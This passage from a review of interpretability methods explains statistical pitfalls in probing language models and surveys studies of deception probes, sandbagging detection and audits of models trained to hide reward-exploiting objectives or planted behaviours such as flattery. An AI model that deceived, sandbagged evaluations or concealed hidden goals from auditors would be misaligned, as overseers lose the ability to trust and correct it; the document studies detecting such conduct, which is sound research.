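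Researchers could intervene on either the motive or the brain signal. To change the motive, they could tell some participants that a computer had forced the partner to make the sacrifice. These people would be spared just as many shocks but would have no kindness to repay, so both their generosity and the decoder's "reciprocity" answers should decrease. To change the brain signal, researchers could use a drug or stimulation and see whether people repay kindness less while still helping those in pain. An effect on both kinds of giving would be hard to interpret. For example, painkillers such as paracetamol can reduce both physical pain and the hurt of rejection, but Woo and colleagues think this may reflect a general effect on unpleasant feelings.

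A motive should also predict what a person will do when circumstances change. Someone who gives to repay a kindness should give less once they have repaid it, while someone who gives out of empathy should give less once the partner stops suffering. If the decoder could predict these changes for individuals better than their group assignment did, its success would no longer depend only on the experimenters' label.

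## 2019–2026: the same errors in probes of language models

A language model is an artificial neural network that has learned to predict text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these numbers, using information from other tokens. The numbers at any stage are the network's activations, often several thousand per token in each layer. A probe is a simple decoder trained on activations. To build a probe for grammar, researchers record the activations for many words, label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and fit the probe to predict the label from a weighted sum of the activations.

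A probe works like a brain decoder, with activations in place of voxels, and can overfit just as badly. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes with 8,192 inputs on only 100 prompts, each of which put values in conflict. It therefore scored the probes only on held-out prompts, chose the settings by nested cross-validation, and reran the whole procedure 200 times with shuffled labels.

In other respects, a network is much easier to study than a brain. Anyone who has its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can record every unit separately, while a voxel combines signals from a great many cells. The same text produces the same activations each time, so measurement noise doesn't limit correlations the way scanner noise does in brain imaging. Text is also far cheaper than scanning. Researchers can change an activation and see whether the output changes. They can also build a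 control that neuroscience lacks, a copy of the network with the same structure but random weights.

Testing a probe on new texts from one language model supports a claim about that model only, just as new scanning runs from one volunteer support a claim about that volunteer only. A claim about language models in general requires testing several models.

### Control tasks

If a probe gives 97% of words the correct grammatical label, the network may encode their grammar, or the probe may have learned the labels itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a control task to distinguish these cases. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 grammatical tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. Because the assignment is random, a probe can learn it only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity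 as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on real grammar and 71.2% on the random tags. The difference, 26.0, is its selectivity. A more complex probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate on real grammar, but it also learned most of the random tags, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about the network. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

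Other researchers found selectivity hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on real grammar. By that measure it was the least selective probe compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the mistaken assumption that activations cannot contain the answer to a random task. Activations record which word is present, which is all the control task requires.

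Researchers still use control tasks, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes. They are most informative when designed around a particular shortcut, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). Its probes predicted whether activations copied from one point in a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Early points succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis outperformed their controls, so they were detecting more than position.

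### One hundred networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after the 2009 salmon scan, proposes a more general control. The researchers replaced all the weights of BERT, a language model, with random numbers, then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance in cross-validation.

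These two results have different causes. The correlations repeat the error shown in the salmon study: the researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests and expected the correlations to disappear once it was applied. The probe's success is real, because a random network still receives the text, whereas a dead salmon's brain holds no information about a photograph. The network scrambles a given word in much the same way each time, so "terrible" and "wonderful" produce different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with which reviews. This doesn't show that the network has worked out the sentiment.

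The proposed test compares the trained network with random ones:

1. Train a probe on the trained network and record its held-out accuracy.
2. Replace the network's weights with random numbers, and train and test a new probe in exactly the same way.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are B random networks.
4. Count the random networks that did at least as well as the trained one, and calculate

p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1)

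The added 1 stands for the trained network. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to hold any rank among the B + 1 networks. If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about .04. The lowest possible p with 100 random networks is 1/101, or about .01. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below .05 (1/21, or about .048), but a study that tests each of 12 layers and applies a Bonferroni correction needs at least 239.

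An ordinary permutation test, which shuffles the labels, shows whether the activations predict the label at all. Comparison with random networks shows whether training the network improved that prediction, and a probe can easily pass the first test and fail the second.

Researchers tested probes for sentiment using 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, so it may well represent sentiment to a degree that this test was too weak to detect.

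Probes for grammar beat the random networks only in the middle layers, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always gives the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers contain no grammatical information. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so their embeddings contain most of the information a probe needs, and random layers preserve it.

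The third experiment revisited an earlier finding that a probe could predict a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations for its name, which some took as a sign that the model contains a map of the world. The researchers used a small model, Pythia-160m, and this time kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and clearly better by the end. Much of the geographic information was therefore already in the embeddings. Because embeddings are also learned in training, the experiment shows where the model stores this information and is not evidence that the model lacks it.

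### Rival views of the problem

The paper also argues that better statistics will not be enough, because several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. Its example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, because the other is sufficient. A researcher who checks only whether the remaining part still gives the right output therefore cannot tell if the mechanism is A, B or both. Forcing either unit to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that both are involved. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the competing explanations.

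Some researchers think these failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper's response is that most fixes so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, were statistical remedies introduced one at a time. This is true, but it also implies that fixing individual methods has worked in some cases. Others think a network really does run one particular algorithm, which research should aim to recover. That may be so, according to the paper, but the evidence must still distinguish that algorithm from the alternatives. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always help, since A and B in the example are equally simple.

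A fourth view treats explanations as descriptive statistics, with no causal content. That is adequate for a claim that activations predict a label, but many papers claim that a component carries out a step, which only an intervention can test. The last view judges an explanation by whether it is useful in practice. The paper's reply to this view, its most convincing, is that a test of usefulness with no random baseline can make a worthless method look useful. The paper exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them.

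### How much the words give away

Another control requires less computation because it doesn't use the network. Researchers train a classifier on word counts from the same texts and check whether the probe outperforms it. Studies usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

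*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) applied this check to probes for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Word counts alone reached 0.91 and 0.97 on two sets of replies from the model Gemma, and the probes added only 0.01 to 0.03. For the model Llama, word counts reached 0.84 and 0.88, and the probes added 0.03 to 0.08. Without the word-count comparison, the probes' scores would greatly overstate how much the activations contributed.

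The result depends on what is being classified. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts scored 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic language and attempts to get around a model's safety training, probably because both have distinctive vocabularies. For sentiment, word counts scored 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that used activations. Word counts miss, for example, that "not bad" is praise. The paper's models were more recent than BERT, which may be why their activations helped when BERT's did not beat random networks.

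### A probe for the intention to deceive

Deception is closer to a motive than grammar or geography. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a deception probe that several later studies have built on. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe its training:

- Take a true statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
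- Insert it as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
- Record the activations for every token of the reply except the last five, so that the sentence breaks off before it becomes true or false.
- Train a logistic regression to tell which instruction came first.

The recorded words are identical in both conditions, so counting the words in the reply can't tell them apart, and the probe has to use something the instruction changed inside the network. The probe scored above 0.96 in much more elaborate tests. In one, a model playing a stock trader hid its use of inside information. In another, a model deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). But the probe also flagged some honest replies, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

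The recipe has worked less well in smaller models. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained a similar probe with 306 facts on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, rather than the original 70-billion-weight model. It was almost perfect on held-out facts but scored 0.706 on lies told in role-play, compared with 0.964 in the original study. Natarajan and colleagues used a 9-billion-weight Gemma model and got an average of 0.689 across ten datasets. The score was 0.518 for sandbagging, hardly better than guessing, and 0.374 for lies about facts that the model knew, so the probe rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies more often than not. In one such case, the model played a spokesperson for Boeing and answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

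Natarajan and colleagues nevertheless concluded that these probes detect deceptive intent. They trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. The facts therefore matter little, but this doesn't establish that the probes detect intent, because a probe that detected only the lingering effect of the instruction would also depend heavily on the instruction's wording. The label records only what someone told the model to do, and the label in the 2016 study of generosity had the same limit.

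### Lies the probe has not seen

Held-out examples from the same dataset can't show whether a probe detects lying or a shortcut, because they share any shortcut in the training data. A harder test uses a different kind of lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained six types of probe on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and tested them on four kinds of lie that were not in the training data. In one, the model had to convince a user of something false about itself. In the other three, it hid what it knew about a user's gender, picked a wrong answer to a hazardous question, or denied knowing the answer.

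The average AUROC for each type of probe was between 0.41 and 0.48, but scores varied widely between kinds of lie. An ordinary logistic probe on a later layer scored 0.84 when the model was trying to convince a user and 0.13 when it denied hazardous knowledge. A score of 0.13 is too far below 0.5 to be noise. The probe usually rated these denials as more honest than the honest responses, perhaps because a cautious refusal to help resembles honesty in the training data.

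Probes trained and tested within each dataset averaged 0.93. They used activations from a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive. The fair comparison is with a probe trained on other lies using the same kind of activations, which averaged 0.41. The activations contained information that separated the two classes, but training on other lies did not produce a probe that used it. Some of that information may be specific to the dataset and unrelated to lying.

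Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), including Kriegeskorte, who led the 2009 work on circular analysis, reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained a separate probe on each of five kinds of true and false statement, about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four, but the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on every kind at once did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues inferred that a general signal for truth exists and that training on one kind of statement fails to isolate it.

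The inference is reasonable, but the combined probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie it was tested on, so its success doesn't show whether it would detect a new kind. Ying and colleagues also found that pushing the network's activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing them along the general direction made it slightly worse. The general signal may therefore predict truthfulness without helping to produce it.

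### Choosing on the test data

Researchers usually train a probe on each layer of a language model and report the best one. If they choose that layer using the test data, the selection is circular and the reported score is too high. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) avoids this with nested cross-validation. *Legible Failures* (2026) uses a simpler three-way split, training the probe on one third of the data, choosing the layer on another and computing the score on the last. The chosen layer changed between runs in 10 of 16 models, so one good score is not enough to show that a network stores something in a particular layer.

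The inflation from choosing a layer is usually modest. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured it at 0.001 to 0.019. This is expected because a study compares a few dozen layers at most, and neighbouring layers have similar activations, whereas the imaging studies of the 2000s searched tens of thousands of voxels in fewer than 20 people. The inflation can be larger when datasets are small or noisy. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found an average inflation of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191 in networks trained on electrical recordings from the scalp. In nine of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the network's output only because the researchers had picked it on the test data.

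Choosing among many probes leaves more room for error. Natarajan and colleagues wrote dozens of instruction pairs and trained a probe on each. The average AUROC rose by 0.032 when they chose the best overall probe using separate validation examples, but by 0.108 when they chose the best probe for each dataset using that dataset's own test scores. They labelled the second figure a ceiling found after the fact, but they list it in their conclusion as an achieved improvement. If 16 probes were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 0.03, the best would score about 0.05 above average by chance.

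Part of the 0.108 is real, because different probes suit different lies. Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, picked the best of 16 probes on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The chosen probes' average score on the second halves would be a fair replacement for the 0.108.

Splitting matched pairs between training and test data causes leakage, as splitting families does in brain studies. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), each example had two nearly identical versions with opposite labels. A random split often put one version in the training data and the other in the test data, and the probe gave the second version the label of the first. Accuracy was 24%, far below chance. It rose to 56% when the researchers kept both versions on the same side of the split. Deception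 probes also rely on matched pairs, so they need the same precaution.

Small samples persist too. Text is easy to produce, but good examples of deception are hard to write. One widely used test set has 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies. If these were independent, a probe that couldn't detect deception at all would score between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of such tests.

A researcher needs a cut-off to call a particular reply deceptive, but AUROC measures only whether the probe ranks replies correctly. Bajwa and Poesio chose AUROC partly because no cut-off was comparable between the training data and new data. Moustafa and colleagues found that, with a cut-off fixed at 0.5, the logistic probe on the later layer caught 99% of lies in one dataset and none in another. Picking a new cut-off for each dataset would hide this failure by using the labels that the probe is supposed to predict.

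### Who decides what counts as deception

All these scores depend on the labels being right. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to create a false belief in someone to achieve something. They give three reasons.

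A misleading act may be a reflex. An opossum deceives predators by playing dead without any idea of what they believe, while a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. To tell the difference, researchers have to vary what the audience seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes.

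The model may also be role-playing. In one common test, it plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the US president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions, describing how it snapped to attention and kept its face calm. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like these, it very often named an AI safety researcher. An actor who says false lines is not deceiving the audience, so a probe that doesn't flag deception here could be correct, even though the dataset counts that result as a miss.

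Finally, a prompt can change what the model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. If Gemini had come to treat the claim as true, its statement "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie. The same problem affects any dataset that establishes a model's beliefs in one conversation and labels its statements in another.

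Smith and colleagues considered several ways round these problems. Researchers could look for known falsehoods instead of deception, but would still have to establish what the model believes. They could take labels from models that write out an intention to deceive in their reasoning, but a probe validated on those cases might detect only deception that a model puts into words. Natural cases are more realistic but harder to label. Smith and colleagues do not deny that a probe trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones, but they argue that nobody can check this without trustworthy examples of strategic deception.

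### Models with a known secret

Another approach is to give a model a hidden objective and test whether investigators can find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. The teams could not adjust their analysis until it gave the right answer, because they did not know what that was. Most brain-decoding studies lacked this protection. But the exercise covered only one model with one objective, and people who already know the objective cannot take part in a repeat.

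Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, so wrong guesses were not penalised. Investigating models with nothing planted would show how often each tool raises a false alarm.

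The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied text openings for the model to continue. Tools that read or changed activations did less well. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, they made results slightly worse.

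One of those tools pushed activations in an "honest" direction, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The models often generated confessions to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. If researchers had not already known the models' real faults, they might have taken the confessions as evidence that the tool worked.

There is a trace of double dipping even here, because the researchers developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models and the published results appear to include those 12. In their main example of a successful activation-reading tool, the tool raised detection from one run in 16 to eight in 16 on a model sceptical of AI regulation, but that model was among the 12. Tuning cannot explain the whole pattern, because the 12 also included models trained on example conversations, and activation tools made almost no difference on models of that kind. Reporting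 the other 44 models separately would show how much the overlap mattered.

Sheshadri and colleagues also note that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a network. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also scores tools by how much they help an AI agent, similarly questions whether the benefits measured in earlier work with planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Researchers know for certain only what they put in the training data. They can confirm that a model now flatters users, as Sheshadri and colleagues did by testing each model in 50 scenarios, but they can't tell from the training data whether it does so to achieve something or out of automatic habit.
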